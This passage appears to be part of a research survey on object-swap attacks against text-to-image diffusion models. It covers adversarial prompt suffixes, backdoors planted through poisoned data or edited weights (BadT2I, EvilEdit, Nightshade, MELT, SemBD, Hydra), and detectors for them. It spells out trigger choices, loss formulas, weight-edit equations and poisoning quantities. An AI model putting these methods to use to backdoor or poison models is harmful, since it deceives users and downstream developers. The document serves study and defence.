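Studies disagree on whether a suffix made for one model works on another. Yang and colleagues found that suffixes from version 1.4 succeeded on 50.4% of images from version 2.1, which has a different CLIP encoder, and suffixes from 2.1 succeeded on 66.8% of images from 1.4. Shahgir and colleagues report that their suffixes did not work in either direction, but give no rates. The difference may come from the prompts. Yang and colleagues used short prompts such as "a photo of knife", which contain much less to override than the full scenes used by Shahgir and colleagues, who also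 required the rest of the scene to be preserved. For OpenAI's DALL·E 3, Yang and colleagues show two successes without a rate, and Shahgir and colleagues report failure. DALL·E 3 rewrites prompts before generating images, which makes suffixes made for other models less reliable.

### Swapping an object without naming it

Zhang and colleagues define the problem more strictly. Given a clean prompt that has nothing to do with the target, the attacker must find an altered prompt that meets three requirements:

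- An image classifier assigns the resulting picture to the target category.
- A keyword detector finds no word related to the target in the altered prompt.
- The similarity between the clean and altered prompts stays above a set limit.

They keep the prompts similar by restricting what the attacker may change. Suffix addition leaves the sentence unchanged and appends up to five words. Word substitution keeps the nouns and replaces words such as verbs, adjectives and prepositions. To satisfy the keyword detector, they remove the ten words nearest to the target in Word2Vec, a model that places words with related meanings close together. The search then moves the prompt's embedding towards ten pictures of the target, with a rounding step much like Yang and colleagues' projection.

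The test combined 100 prompts with ten targets, including a toucan, a pizza and a tractor, on Stable Diffusion 2.1. Suffix addition produced the target in 17.9% of images, and word substitution did so in 25.7%. Under the same constraints, RIATIG, an earlier targeted method based on a genetic algorithm, produced the target in at most 1.3%.

Adding more words helped, with the target appearing in 1.6% of images after one added word and 11.0% after three. Word substitution also worked better when Zhang and colleagues replaced several kinds of words together. Replacing only prepositions produced the target in 2.4% of images, only adjectives and adverbs in 4.0%, and only verbs in 6.8%. These rates add up to 13.2%, about half the rate from replacing all of them together.

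These rates are far below Yang and colleagues' 86.4% on the same version of the model, but the two tests differ too much to say that one search is better. Zhang and colleagues used full sentences, such as "An orange is rolling off the kitchen counter", different targets, a different judge and different rules for barring related words.

### How the added words take over

A suffix could work by changing how the encoder represents the source object, or by outweighing it. Shahariar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Parts of Speech*, tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.5. They encoded the original prompt and the suffix separately, so that neither could affect the other, then joined the two outputs. The model still drew the target in every successful attack they repeated this way. This result fits how cross-attention works, since each region's attention is divided among all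 the tokens.

Du and colleagues did the same with two ordinary prompts, "A photo of a mountain" and "A photo of a peafowl". Almost nothing of the mountain remained in the picture. They think the object whose outline forms first during denoising dominates the picture, and they found across 1,000 images that some objects form much faster than others.

Shape also seems to matter. The prompt "a silver salmon and a feather" produced a feather with the outline of a salmon. When Du and colleagues started an image with the salmon prompt and switched to the feather prompt after about eight steps, the feather took on the fish's shape. When they switched to "a magician" instead, nothing like a magician appeared. These are only a few examples, but they suggest that a swap is easier when the target fits the shape the source has already taken.

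Zhang and colleagues looked for signs of success at two points in the model, one of which was the text encoder. They used CLIP to classify each altered prompt by its text alone. Of the prompts classified as the target category, 66.9% produced at least one picture of the target in ten attempts, compared with 21.8% of all altered prompts. A tester can therefore pick out promising suffixes before generating any pictures.

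The other was the first attention map, which shows how the words relate to regions of the picture at the start of denoising. Zhang and colleagues inspected the maps for successful prompts with a one-word suffix and could already recognise the target in 83.6% of them. They do not report the same figure for failed prompts, so it is hard to say how well the map predicts the outcome.

### Why a swap may work in only one direction

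Shahgir and colleagues tried ten times to turn a swan on a lake into a horse and failed every time, but nine of ten attempts to turn the horse into a swan succeeded. If both directions were equally easy, a split this uneven would occur about once in 8,000 such tests. Other pairs were more balanced. Changing a man reading in a library into a woman succeeded 70% of the time, and the reverse succeeded 50% of the time. A dragon and a knight, each beside a treasure chest, were hard to swap in either direction.

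They tested three possible explanations. The base success rate is the share of images that match the target prompt when the model is given that prompt directly, without an attack. If this rate is low, an attack has little chance of succeeding. They generated 64 images per prompt and counted a rate of at least 90% as high.

Perplexity measures how unlikely a sentence is under a language model. One might expect attacks to succeed more often when the target sentence is more natural, for example when it describes a swan in a lake rather than a horse in a lake.

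The baseline distance difference concerns what the model would draw if nobody named an object. Shahgir and colleagues replaced the object with a blank padding token, as in "A ___ swimming in a lake", and used the encoder's output as a baseline. They then compared the target and source prompts with it:

difference = distance(target, baseline) − distance(source, baseline)

A negative value means the target is nearer the baseline, so the attack pushes the model towards something it already tends to produce. The paper's formula uses cosine similarities, which would reverse the sign, but the reported results fit this explanation only if the quantity is a distance. Exchanging the source and the target changes the sign of the difference but not its size, which is how the measure can account for swaps that work in only one direction.

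| Source → target | Difference | Success | Success in reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plane → hot air balloon, in a sunset sky | −0.10 | 80% | 0% |
| Cabin → backpack, on a mountain | −0.08 | 90% | 20% |
| Fish → turtle, in an aquarium | −0.05 | 90% | 0% |
| Human → robot, dancing in the rain | −0.10 | 60% | 0% |

Shahgir and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the effect. Across all 100 handwritten pairs, the relationship was weaker, with a correlation of −0.39 between the difference and the success rate, which accounts for about 15% of the variation. The correlation was 0.28 for the base success rate and 0.05 for perplexity, so the naturalness of the sentence had almost no predictive value.

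The two useful measures work better together:

| Model draws the target reliably | Target nearer the baseline | Handwritten pairs, version 2.1 | Caption pairs, version 2.1 | Handwritten pairs, version 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 60% | 35% | 55% |
| Yes | No | 17% | 21% | 25% |
| No | Yes | 17% | 13% | 12% |
| No | No | 5% | 9% | 6% |

For the handwritten pairs on version 2.1, the success rate ranges from 60% when both conditions hold to about 5% when neither does, though each of those groups contains only 19 to 31 pairs. On the larger set of caption pairs, the rate is again highest when both conditions hold and lowest when neither does, but the gap is much smaller, 35% against 9%. The measures can indicate which pairs deserve more testing, but they can't predict the result for any one pair.

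A tester can't guess the baseline from common sense. Stable Diffusion, for example, strongly favours a turtle in an aquarium, where most people would put a fish. The choice of pairs can therefore greatly raise or lower a published success rate. Testing every pair in both directions prevents the most obvious distortion.

### When the suffix simply names the target

Many of these suffixes contain the target's name or something close to it. Those "attacks" may just be badly written requests for two objects. Shahgir and colleagues acknowledge that their search tends to include the target word. Of the six one-way examples for which they print full suffixes, four contain the target's name or part of it (balloon, backpack, mall and robot), and the other two contain "pumpkin" for a jack-o'-lantern and "tortoise" for a turtle.

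Banning the word does little to stop this. When Shahgir and colleagues banned "castle", the search found "palace", "chateau" and "fort", or split the word, as in "cast le", and the attack succeeded no less often.

MMP-Attack removes more synonyms, but its suffixes are open to the same objection. Yang and colleagues list all 40. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, 18 of the 20 contain a word that names or clearly suggests the target, such as "coupe" and "buick" for a car, "chihuahua" for a dog, or "dagger" for a knife. For version 2.1, at least 19 of the 20 do. Yang and colleagues call these "cheating" suffixes.

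Zhang and colleagues' stricter keyword detector also lets through words that hint at the target object. Their successful prompts include "pepperoni" for a pizza, "spitfire" for a warplane and "deere", a tractor maker, for a tractor. A few hints are less obvious to an English reader, such as "pollo" (Spanish for chicken) for a cockerel.

The objection describes the words correctly, but it doesn't explain some of the results. Yang and colleagues say that adding the target's name to the prompt does not work. In one of their examples, "a photo of car rwby migration reed mone" produces birds, but the model still draws a car when any one of the four extra words is used alone.

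Shahariar and colleagues measured how much their attack depends on naming the target object. It succeeded for 65% of noun pairs when the suffix could contain the target word and for 51% when it could not, so most of the effect remained without the name. The ban covered the word and its fragments but not its synonyms, and one suffix for turning a swan into a boat included "vessel".

Yang and colleagues give no success rate for adding the plain name to the prompt. This matters because older models often fail to draw both objects when a user requests two, so just naming a second object might remove the first from some images.

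A tester can measure how much the search for a suffix adds by also generating images from the source prompt followed by the target's name, using the same seeds as for the attack. If the suffix swaps the object in 80% of images and the plain name does so in 30%, the search has added 50 percentage points. The other 30 reflect how the model handles ordinary requests.

How much the objection matters also depends on who alters the prompt. Someone writing their own prompt could ask for a dog directly and doesn't need a suffix. A third party who adds words to another person's prompt needs them to go unnoticed, and an obvious hint, such as "terriers" at the end of a request for a knife, makes the attack easier to spot even if it works every time.

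### Changing other parts of speech

Shahariar and colleagues applied Shahgir and colleagues' search to six kinds of word. For each kind, they took 20 photo captions and wrote five versions of each with one word changed, which gave 100 pairs. They ran the search five times per pair to find ten-token suffixes, and generated seven images per suffix. A suffix succeeded if at least four of its seven images passed a CLIP-based test, and a pair succeeded if any of its five suffixes did.

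| Word changed | Target word allowed in the suffix | Target word barred |
|---|---|---|
| Noun | 65% | 51% |
| Proper noun | 40% | 31% |
| Adjective | 29% | 24% |
| Verb | 15% | 12% |
| Number | 13% | 11% |
| Adverb | 3% | 1% |

The 65% for nouns is much higher than Shahgir and colleagues' 26.4%, but it counts the best of five searches for each pair. If every pair were equally easy, a 19% chance of success per search would produce that 65%.

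Shahariar and colleagues partly attribute the differences to how many of its ten tokens an attack needs. They replaced tokens with blanks to see which removals made the attack fail. Successful attacks on nouns needed 7.8 tokens on average, and those on adverbs needed 9.0, although only three adverb attacks succeeded.

Attack success rates can be low for reasons other than the model's robustness. Stable Diffusion 1.5 is unreliable at drawing a given number of animals even when the prompt is unaltered. Two people who checked the number attacks found that most pictures matched neither the original prompt nor the target. Some adverbs also barely affect a picture, which leaves an attack little to change. For example, a bench "beautifully shaded by a tree" looks much like one "partly shaded by a tree".

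Attempts to change an adjective can fail in another way, by producing a picture that combines both versions. An attempt to turn a purple grape green could give a grape of mixed colour, and a white swan could become partly black. Shahgir and colleagues had also found colours difficult, and never managed to turn a red car blue. Attempts to change a noun can fail similarly, putting a car and a motorcycle in the same picture.

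### What carries over to newer models

The success rates so far come from Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1, each of which uses a single CLIP text encoder. A suffix that exploits one encoder may not affect another. Shahariar and colleagues found that suffixes created for version 1.5 worked on version 1.4, which has the same encoder, but not on version 2.1.

FLUX.1 relies mainly on T5 rather than CLIP. CLIP gives FLUX.1-dev only one summary embedding of the prompt, according to *TEA* (2026). In *Erased, But Not Forgotten*, Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested prompt attacks designed for Stable Diffusion on FLUX models whose developers had tried to remove certain concepts. The attacks did poorly at restoring those concepts.

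Jiang and colleagues point to how T5 represents words. For each encoder, they averaged the difference between prompts with and without one concept across 50 pairs, then found the vocabulary words nearest to that average. The nearest words were closely related to the concept in CLIP but unrelated in T5, where they included "matter" and "according". They conclude that T5 captures the meaning of whole sentences and so provides little guidance for a word-by-word search, although they show this for only one concept.

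The amount of computation is another obstacle. T5's output for a prompt can be a table of 256 rows by 4,096 columns, nearly 18 times as large as CLIP's. Jiang and colleagues say optimising a single prompt for FLUX can take more than 20 minutes. That would slow a large test but would be unlikely to stop an attacker who needs only one suffix.

Other results show that FLUX still responds to altered prompts. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) reports that two older attacks still made FLUX-Schnell produce forbidden content for 68% to 85% of prompts after developers had tried to remove it with one of four earlier methods. In *DiSCO* (2026), suffixes written by a language model raised the rate of forbidden images from 12.6% to 23.5% on FLUX and from 24.5% to 38.5% on Stable Diffusion 1.4. These tests count any forbidden image as a success, so the results show that added words can steer FLUX but not how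 often they could replace a dog with a cat.

Very few published studies test targeted swaps by prompt on Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX or current closed models, and none of the 2025 and 2026 work described here reports a success rate for one. *CAHS-Attack* still attacks Stable Diffusion's CLIP encoder and does not choose a replacement object. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) presents CLIP encoders trained to withstand small spelling changes. These encoders keep images from SDXL, a larger Stable Diffusion model, closer to the caption under attack, but that attack has no chosen target either. *Tuning Just Enough* does replace objects in Stable Diffusion 3, but by altering the text encoders' weights.

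Swapping an object by adding a suffix may be harder on a newer model such as Stable Diffusion 3, which draws two requested objects together much more reliably than version 1.5. If the suffix mentions a terrier, a model that follows prompts well should tend to draw the terrier beside the original object instead of replacing it. But better prompt-following could also help an attacker who writes a fluent phrase telling the model to leave out the original object.

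Suffixes found on Stable Diffusion 1.4 may fail on a newer model only because it has a different text encoder. A more informative test would search for suffixes using the newer model's own text encoder if it is public, and otherwise try fluent suffixes written by a language model.

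## How a swap is planted through training data or weights

An attacker who can change a model's weights can pick a word and alter the model until that word produces a cat, instead of searching for odd words that already do.

Few people can afford to train their own model. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) puts the cost of training the first Stable Diffusion at 150,000 GPU hours, or about $600,000. Some people instead download a model and fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on their own pictures. *EvilEdit* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes an attacker who uploads an altered copy of a model from an account called "runwaym1", hoping that people will mistake it for the official "runwayml". *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning* (Zhai, Pu and colleagues, 2023) also considers an outside firm that tampers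 with a model a customer has paid it to train.

The attacker usually plants a backdoor. For example, the model draws cats instead of dogs for the word "dog", but only when the prompt also contains a trigger, such as a particular word or character. Someone who tries a few ordinary prompts after downloading the model will see nothing wrong. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the altered model draws speed limit signs in place of stop signs. If a developer trained a traffic-sign recogniser on those pictures without looking at them, the mistake would carry over to the recogniser.

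The trigger still has to get into the prompt. *Tuning Just Enough* points out that people copy prompts from strangers and use tools that rewrite their prompts, and either practice could add a hidden trigger character. An attacker can also choose a trigger phrase that users are likely to type themselves.

### Training "dog" to mean "cat"

BadT2I, the method of Zhai and colleagues, uses 250 pictures of dogs and 250 of cats from LAION, a public collection of captioned images from the web. The attack changes the captions of the cat pictures, so that "A cat sits in an opened overturned umbrella" becomes "A dog sits in an opened overturned umbrella", with a trigger in front. The trigger is a zero-width space, an invisible character that the text encoder still processes.

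The training uses two copies of Stable Diffusion 1.4. One copy, the teacher, never changes. The other, the student, becomes the backdoored model. Both receive the same noisy picture and predict the noise in it, and the training reduces two errors:

L_swap = ‖student(noisy cat picture, "[trigger] a dog…") − teacher(noisy cat picture, "a cat…")‖²

L_keep = ‖student(noisy dog picture, "a dog…") − teacher(noisy dog picture, "a dog…")‖²

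L_swap is small when the student treats "trigger plus dog" as the teacher treats "cat". L_keep is small when the student still handles an ordinary request for a dog as it did before. The total is

L = λ · L_swap + (1 − λ) · L_keep

with λ = 0.5, so the two errors count equally.

The student learns to match the teacher's prediction rather than the true noise, and that prediction already reflects what the original model learned about cats. Zhai and colleagues chose this target because 250 pictures are too few to learn from directly, and a student trained on the true noise might memorise them.

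The student seems to have learned more than a replacement for one word. A triggered prompt for a "puppy" produced a kitten, although "puppy" did not appear in the training captions.

After 8,000 training steps, the dog-to-cat swap worked in 65.8% of images and a motorbike-to-bicycle swap in 73.0%. Zhai and colleagues scored the images with a classifier they had trained on photographs of the two objects. They do not report separately how often images showed both animals or neither.

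The attack did not reduce overall image quality as measured by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares a large set of generated pictures with a set of real ones. The original model scored 12.97 and the two backdoored models scored 12.75 and 12.95, where lower is better. But each score summarizes pictures generated from 10,000 captions of everyday scenes, most of which have nothing to do with dogs or motorbikes, so FID could easily miss damage to the few words that the attack targets.

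Other groups measured lower success rates for BadT2I in their own comparisons. Wang and colleagues measured 47.5%, using "beautiful cat" as the trigger and a zebra as the target. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured 53.6% in *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*.

### Changing the weights without training

EvilEdit produces a similar backdoor without images or training. It changes the cross-attention matrices that map each token's embedding to its key and value. If the trigger's key and value match the target's, the rest of the network processes the two identically.

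For each of these matrices W, EvilEdit looks for a new matrix W* that minimises

‖W*·c_trigger − W·c_target‖² + λ‖W* − W‖²

Here c_trigger and c_target are the embeddings of the trigger and the target. The first term makes the new matrix treat the trigger as the old one treated the target. The second keeps the new matrix close to the old one. Because this is an ordinary least-squares problem, a formula gives the exact answer. When the trigger is a single embedding, the formula simplifies to

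W* = W + W(c_target − c_trigger)·c_triggerᵀ / (|c_trigger|² + λ)

This form shows how the edit affects other words. The key or value of any word shifts in proportion to the dot product of its embedding with the trigger's. Suppose that |c_trigger|² is 9 and λ is 1:

| Word | Dot product with the trigger | Share of the full shift |
|---|---|---|
| The trigger itself | 9 | 9 / 10 = 90% |
| A related word | 4.5 | 4.5 / 10 = 45% |
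| An unrelated word | 0 | 0% |

Words related to the trigger could therefore also set off the swap, such as "cat" alone when the trigger is "beautiful cat". Wang and colleagues prevent this with a whitelist, which penalizes changes to the keys and values of "beautiful" and "cat" when each word appears by itself.

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the edit took about one second and changed 2.2% of the denoising network's parameters, while BadT2I took about 12 hours. Wang and colleagues then generated 1,000 images from the prompt "a photo of a beautiful cat", and a classifier labelled all of them as zebras. FID rose only from 16.16 to 16.29.

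The 100% rate comes from one short sentence with almost no scene to preserve. Wang and colleagues also show successful swaps in longer prompts, such as a stop sign beside a crossroads, but do not report a separate rate for them.

### Poisoning pictures that a developer will collect

Both of these attacks require control of the model, but Nightshade only requires posting pictures on the web where a developer may collect them for training. It also has no trigger, so a model trained on the poisoned pictures draws the wrong object whenever someone uses the ordinary word.

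An attack on the word "dog" has to outweigh only the pictures that teach the model about dogs, even if the developer trains on hundreds of millions of pictures. Shan and colleagues counted words in the captions of LAION-Aesthetic, which has 600 million captioned pictures. "Dog" appears in the captions of about 0.1% of them, or 600,000. Over 92% of the nouns they counted each appear with fewer than 240,000 pictures. Including pictures for related words, such as "puppy", raises these numbers, but most concepts still have a very small share of the dataset.

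One way to plant a swap is plain mislabelling, such as pairing pictures of cats with captions about dogs. An attacker can do this on a web page by putting the false caption in the picture's alternative text, which browsers normally show only if the picture fails to load. In tests, the swap needed 500 to 1,000 such pairs. A developer could find these pairs fairly easily, because the caption and the picture visibly disagree.

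Nightshade hides the mismatch between a poisoned picture and its caption. The attacker starts with a normal picture that fits its caption and makes small changes to the pixels. A person still sees the original object, but the features the model extracts from the picture resemble those of the target object. Shan and colleagues needed fewer than 100 of these pictures to control what SDXL generates for a word, and 50 gave a high chance that a prompt for a car would produce a cow.

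A small number of poisoned pictures can work because ordinary pictures of cars differ in angle, background and caption wording, so their effects on the model partly cancel out, while the poisoned pictures all shift the model in the same direction. Developers also tend to update an existing model with newly collected pictures instead of training a new one from scratch. A count such as 50 poisoned pictures therefore means little without the number of clean pictures in the same round of training, and a tester should ask for both.

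The effect of poisoning one concept spreads to related words. For example, poisoning "fantasy art" also changed the results for "dragon" and for Michael Whelan, a fantasy artist. This makes the swap harder to avoid by rewording the prompt, but it makes the attack harder to hide, because more prompts produce a visibly wrong object, such as a cow instead of a car.

Shan and colleagues present Nightshade as protection for artists and other owners of pictures, who can now ask companies not to collect their work but can't enforce the request. Poisoned pictures would discourage companies from ignoring the request, because training on them could damage a model. This use doesn't require the poisoning to go unnoticed. A copy of SDXL subjected to 250 separate attacks stopped producing meaningful images for any prompt.

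### Which part of a newer model has to change

Stable Diffusion 3 has three text encoders, so altering one leaves two that still represent the request correctly. *Tuning Just Enough* tests whether that protects the model. The trigger is a Cyrillic "о" that replaces the Latin "o" in "dog", which readers can't see. The attack trains each encoder separately, without images, so that its output for the altered prompt matches the original encoder's output for the same prompt with the target's name in place of "dog". A second loss term keeps the encoder's output for normal prompts unchanged.

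Altering one encoder, CLIP-G, was enough to produce the target object in 100% of images. The two clean encoders did not prevent the swap.

Replacing the whole scene was harder. Altering both CLIP encoders produced the attacker's scene in 70% of images, and altering T5 as well raised the rate to 98%. Prompt attacks are harder when the rest of the picture has to stay the same, but this attack seems to be easier, probably because the clean encoders still supply a correct description of everything except the dog.

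The choice of target object made almost no difference. The study used one close target (a cat), one moderately close target (a bird) and three unrelated ones (sunglasses, a cup and a banana). It reports only the average over all five, but that average was 100%, so the banana worked as reliably as the cat. The prompts described simple scenes, such as a dog on a sofa, and the study measured success with a version of CLIP trained to recognise the target. The success rate does not account for whether the target looks odd in the scene, as a banana in place of a dog may.

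The attack also takes little compute, because the attacker can leave CLIP-G's 695 million parameters unchanged and train only a small set of additional weights, called a low-rank adapter (LoRA). *Tuning Just Enough* calls its version MELT. With 6.3 million additional weights, about 0.11% of the combined size of the three encoders, MELT produced the target in 99% of images. FID rose from 24.46 to 24.78.

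CLIP-G will not be the right encoder to alter in every model. *Tuning Just Enough* cites an earlier attack that turned dogs into cats on FLUX by altering only T5, as one might expect since FLUX.1 relies on T5. Attack methods also don't always work equally well across models. In a comparison with a single target object, EvilEdit succeeded in 100% of images on Stable Diffusion 1.5 but only 46% on SDXL, while MELT reached 100% on both. A new model that resists one published attack may therefore still be vulnerable to others.

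### Triggers without a fixed word

A service can remove invisible characters and replace look-alike letters before a prompt reaches the model, which would disable the triggers in BadT2I and *Tuning Just Enough*. This filtering can't disable a trigger that has no fixed wording.

Chen and colleagues made SemBD (semantic-level backdoor), which responds when a prompt describes a particular event, in this case a cat chasing a butterfly in a yard. Both "A butterfly was chased by the cat in the yard" and "In the backyard, this cat ran after a butterfly" trigger it. Like EvilEdit, SemBD changes the matrices that produce keys and values, but does so through 800 steps of training on 11 phrasings of the same event. The training needs no images.

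This works because sentences with similar meanings already have similar embeddings, and the values computed from them are even more similar. Trained on 11 phrasings, the backdoor responded to all 100 new ones that GPT-5 wrote. The average success rate across five pairs of trigger and target scenes was 99.9% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 99.6% on SDXL.

To stop the backdoor from responding to descriptions that only partly match the trigger, Chen and colleagues train the model to behave normally on fragments of the trigger sentences. This step cut the share of incomplete descriptions that set off the backdoor from 78% to 3% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 81% to 6% on SDXL.

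Those low rates come from fragments like the ones used in training. Full sentences with one element missing did worse:

| What the prompt leaves out | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| The cat | 7.0% | 37.8% |
| The chase | 14.5% | 13.4% |
| The butterfly | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| The yard | 17.8% | 30.0% |
| Nothing, but another animal or action takes its place | 6.2% | 8.0% |

An owner of the SDXL version could therefore discover the backdoor by accident when asking for a butterfly in a yard, but prompts unrelated to the trigger never set it off.

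SemBD has not yet produced an object substitution in the strict sense, because the target in each of its five pairs replaces the whole picture. In one, the cat and the butterfly become an astronaut riding a horse on Mars. The method should allow a strict substitution, since the target is just another prompt and could be "a dog in the yard chased a butterfly". Chen and colleagues used targets with several objects partly to evade backdoor detectors, so a simple swap might be easier to detect.

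### Planting many swaps in one model

People who share models often build on each other's versions, so one model may collect several backdoors from different people. A few can coexist easily. Wang and colleagues used EvilEdit to plant five in one model, including one that turned a pen into a llama, and the average success rate was still 99.5%.

Planting many swaps in one model causes problems because each backdoor changes weights that the others also use, and the model may end up unable to draw ordinary objects properly. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Awakening the Hydra*, tested this with eight attackers, each with a different set of object pairs, who altered the same copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 one after another and planted up to 500 swaps in total.

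Their own method, Hydra, is meant to keep the swaps apart. It first searches a list of rare words for a good trigger for each pair. A candidate scores well if it moves the source prompt's embedding towards the target, and loses points if it moves the prompt too far from its original meaning or disturbs prompts about other objects. Hydra then fine-tunes the text encoder and the denoising network on three kinds of example:

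- normal pictures with normal captions
- pictures of the target, with captions that contain the trigger and the source object
- normal pictures whose captions also contain a trigger, which teach the model to ignore it outside its assigned pair

With a trigger in front of "sunglass", for instance, the model draws a sandwich. Without the trigger, it draws sunglasses.

The table shows human judgments of 100 sampled images per model, with one person judging each image. "Normal prompts correct" is the share of images that matched a prompt without a trigger.

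| Method | Swaps planted | Swap succeeded | Normal prompts correct | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 100.0% | 18.7 |
| EvilEdit | 50 | 78.3% | 60.1% | 40.1 |
| EvilEdit | 500 | 25.8% | 22.4% | 80.9 |
| Nightshade | 50 | 81.8% | 83.2% | 22.1 |
| Nightshade | 500 | 86.7% | 59.1% | 21.6 |
| Hydra | 50 | 98.8% | 98.3% | 18.9 |
| Hydra | 500 | 97.5% | 96.6% | 20.1 |

In Nightshade's experiments, FID hardly changed between 50 and 500 swaps, while the model's accuracy on normal prompts fell by 24 percentage points. FID is a poor way to detect swaps because a model can produce good-looking pictures of the wrong things.

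Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison on three datasets, and EvilEdit's results are identical to the last decimal on all three. Separate measurements are unlikely to match so exactly, so these figures may be unreliable. Hydra's results vary across the datasets, and its success rate on ImageNet was 90.2% with 500 swaps. Hydra also worked on newer models, with success rates of 96.6% on SDXL and 94.7% on Stable Diffusion 3.5.

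Much of Hydra's advantage comes from its choice of triggers. With random triggers and the same training, 92.5% of the swaps still succeeded, but accuracy on normal prompts dropped from 98.3% to 45.3%. An attacker who chooses triggers carelessly may therefore reveal the attack by making the model worse on normal prompts.

### How the methods compare

| Method | Access needed | Cost | Trigger | Success rate | Damage to normal output |
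|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I | Control of training | 250 relabelled and 250 normal pictures, 8,000 steps | Invisible character | 66% (dog to cat), 73% (motorbike to bicycle) | FID 12.97 → 12.75 and 12.95 |
| EvilEdit | Attention weights | No pictures, about one second | Ordinary phrase | 100% on one prompt | FID 16.16 → 16.29 |
| Mislabelled pictures | Web pages that a developer collects | 500 to 1,000 pictures | None | High, depending on the number of pictures | The ordinary word draws the wrong object |
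| Nightshade | The same, plus an open model for preparing the pictures | 50 to 100 altered pictures | None | High, depending on the number of pictures | The same, and related words change too |
| MELT | One text encoder of Stable Diffusion 3 | No pictures, 6.3 million extra weights | Look-alike letter | 99% | FID 24.46 → 24.78 |
| SemBD | Attention weights | No pictures, 11 sentences, 800 steps | A described event | 100%, but for whole scenes | FID 24.49 → 23.83 |
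| Hydra | Text encoder and denoising network | Fine-tuning in two stages | Rare word | 97.5% with 500 swaps | FID 18.7 → 20.1 |

The FID values are comparable only within a row, because the studies used different models and test pictures. The success rates mostly count images that show the target object. None is reported with a separate score for whether the rest of the scene was preserved, so what they measure is closer to the looser definitions of success than to full object substitution.

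A more sensitive check for damage is to give the clean and altered models the same prompt and starting noise and compare the two pictures. A measure called LPIPS scores the difference, with 0 for identical pictures. Wang and colleagues measured 0.16 for EvilEdit and 0.22 for BadT2I, while Chen and colleagues measured 0.19 for EvilEdit and 0.33 for SemBD. So these backdoors change ordinary pictures even when FID barely moves, though a user without the original model can't make this comparison.

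### Whether further training removes a swap

Many users fine-tune the models they download, but in most tests this did not erase what an attacker had planted. SemBD still succeeded more than 90% of the time after fine-tuning. For EvilEdit, Wang and colleagues report a success rate after 1,500 fine-tuning steps of up to 90% in one part of their paper and up to 80% in another.

Both tests used the same small dataset of captioned Pokémon pictures. Those captions are unlikely to mention a beautiful cat or a butterfly in a yard, so training on them probably did little to correct how the model responds to those phrases. Fine-tuning on ordinary pictures of cats would be a harder test.

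Hydra's swaps weakened gradually during fine-tuning, but they lasted longer when the user trained only a low-rank adapter instead of all the weights. Wang and colleagues also applied five other attacks to the same model, including EvilEdit and Nightshade. Afterward, 89.2% of the images still showed Hydra's target, down from 98.8%. This result is based on few object pairs, because the six methods shared a pool of 50.

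Zhai and colleagues tested persistence only for a backdoor that stamps a small picture into the corner of the image, not for their object swap. The stamp still appeared after 10,000 steps of ordinary fine-tuning. But the backdoor disappeared quickly when they fine-tuned with the trigger at the start of some normal captions, where the attack had placed it, and more slowly when they put the trigger at random positions. Someone who knows the trigger can easily remove a backdoor this way, but a user who has just downloaded a model doesn't know it.

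## Checking a downloaded model for planted swaps

The methods for finding an unknown trigger depend first on the tester's access to the model. A tester who has the model's files can read everything the model computes, including its attention maps and noise predictions. A customer who uses a model through a company's website sees only the pictures, so fewer methods work.

The tester can also compare the download with a clean copy of the official model. If the download is supposed to be an unmodified official release, its checksum, a short code calculated from the file, should match the publisher's. If someone has fine-tuned the official model, the checksums will differ anyway, but the tester can still list which weights changed. If only the key and value matrices changed, as with EvilEdit, the tester has reason to question the supplier, though some legitimate fine-tuning methods also train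 only those matrices.

The tester must also decide whether to check the model once or to check every prompt. A single check has to find the trigger. *TokenScanner* (2026) scans the full vocabulary for triggers in LoRA add-ons. CLIP has 49,408 tokens, so at two seconds per picture, trying each one once would take about 27 hours. Trying every pair, to cover triggers such as "beautiful cat", would take about 155 years. Hydra's triggers work only beside their assigned source object, so the tester would also have to repeat the scan for each object. Most published detectors therefore check each prompt for a trigger as it arrives.

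### Why a swap is harder to notice than a fixed picture

Some backdoors return the same picture whenever the trigger appears. *UFID* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2024) detects these using only the model's outputs. It generates a picture from each of several slightly altered versions of a prompt and measures how similar the pictures are to one another. They should vary unless the prompt contains a trigger. UFID flags the prompt if the similarity exceeds a threshold set using a few clean prompts.

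An object swap doesn't fit this assumption, because the cats that replace the dogs still appear in different poses and places. *BlackMirror* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured the similarity for both kinds of backdoor. For VillanDiffusion, which returns a fixed picture, it rose from 0.82 on normal prompts to 0.94 on triggered ones. For BadT2I's dog-to-cat swap, it rose only from 0.75 to 0.76. UFID caught 76% of the prompts that triggered this swap but also flagged 52% of clean prompts.

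Comparing the whole picture with the whole prompt doesn't help much either, because the picture still matches most of the prompt. The swap lowered the CLIP similarity between the two only from 0.321 to 0.305.

### Comparing the objects requested with the objects drawn

BlackMirror also needs only outputs, but it compares individual objects. For a triggered request for a dog on a beach, it works like this:

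1. A language model lists the objects in the prompt: dog and beach.
2. A vision-language model lists the objects in the picture five times. BlackMirror keeps those that appear in at least three lists, here cat and beach.
3. The language model compares the two lists. The beach matches, the dog is missing and the cat is new.
4. BlackMirror randomly removes matching objects from the prompt and generates five more pictures. The shortened prompts should still contain the trigger.
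5. The vision-language model checks each picture for the cat and the dog. BlackMirror flags the prompt if the average probability that the cat is present, or that the dog is absent, exceeds 0.999.

The last two steps are essential because pictures often contain things nobody requested, such as a tree. These steps reduced the share of clean prompts that BlackMirror flagged from 93% to 15%, on average across all the attacks tested.

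The results for object swaps on Stable Diffusion 1.5 vary with the pair:

| Backdoor | Swap | Triggered prompts caught | Clean prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I | Dog → cat | 90% | 14% |
| BadT2I | Motorbike → bicycle | 52% | 20% |
| EvilEdit | Cat → zebra | 86% | 10% |
| EvilEdit | Dog → cat | 90% | 10% |
| Personalization | Dog → cat | 96% | 0% |
| Personalization | Backpack → clock | 90% | 13% |

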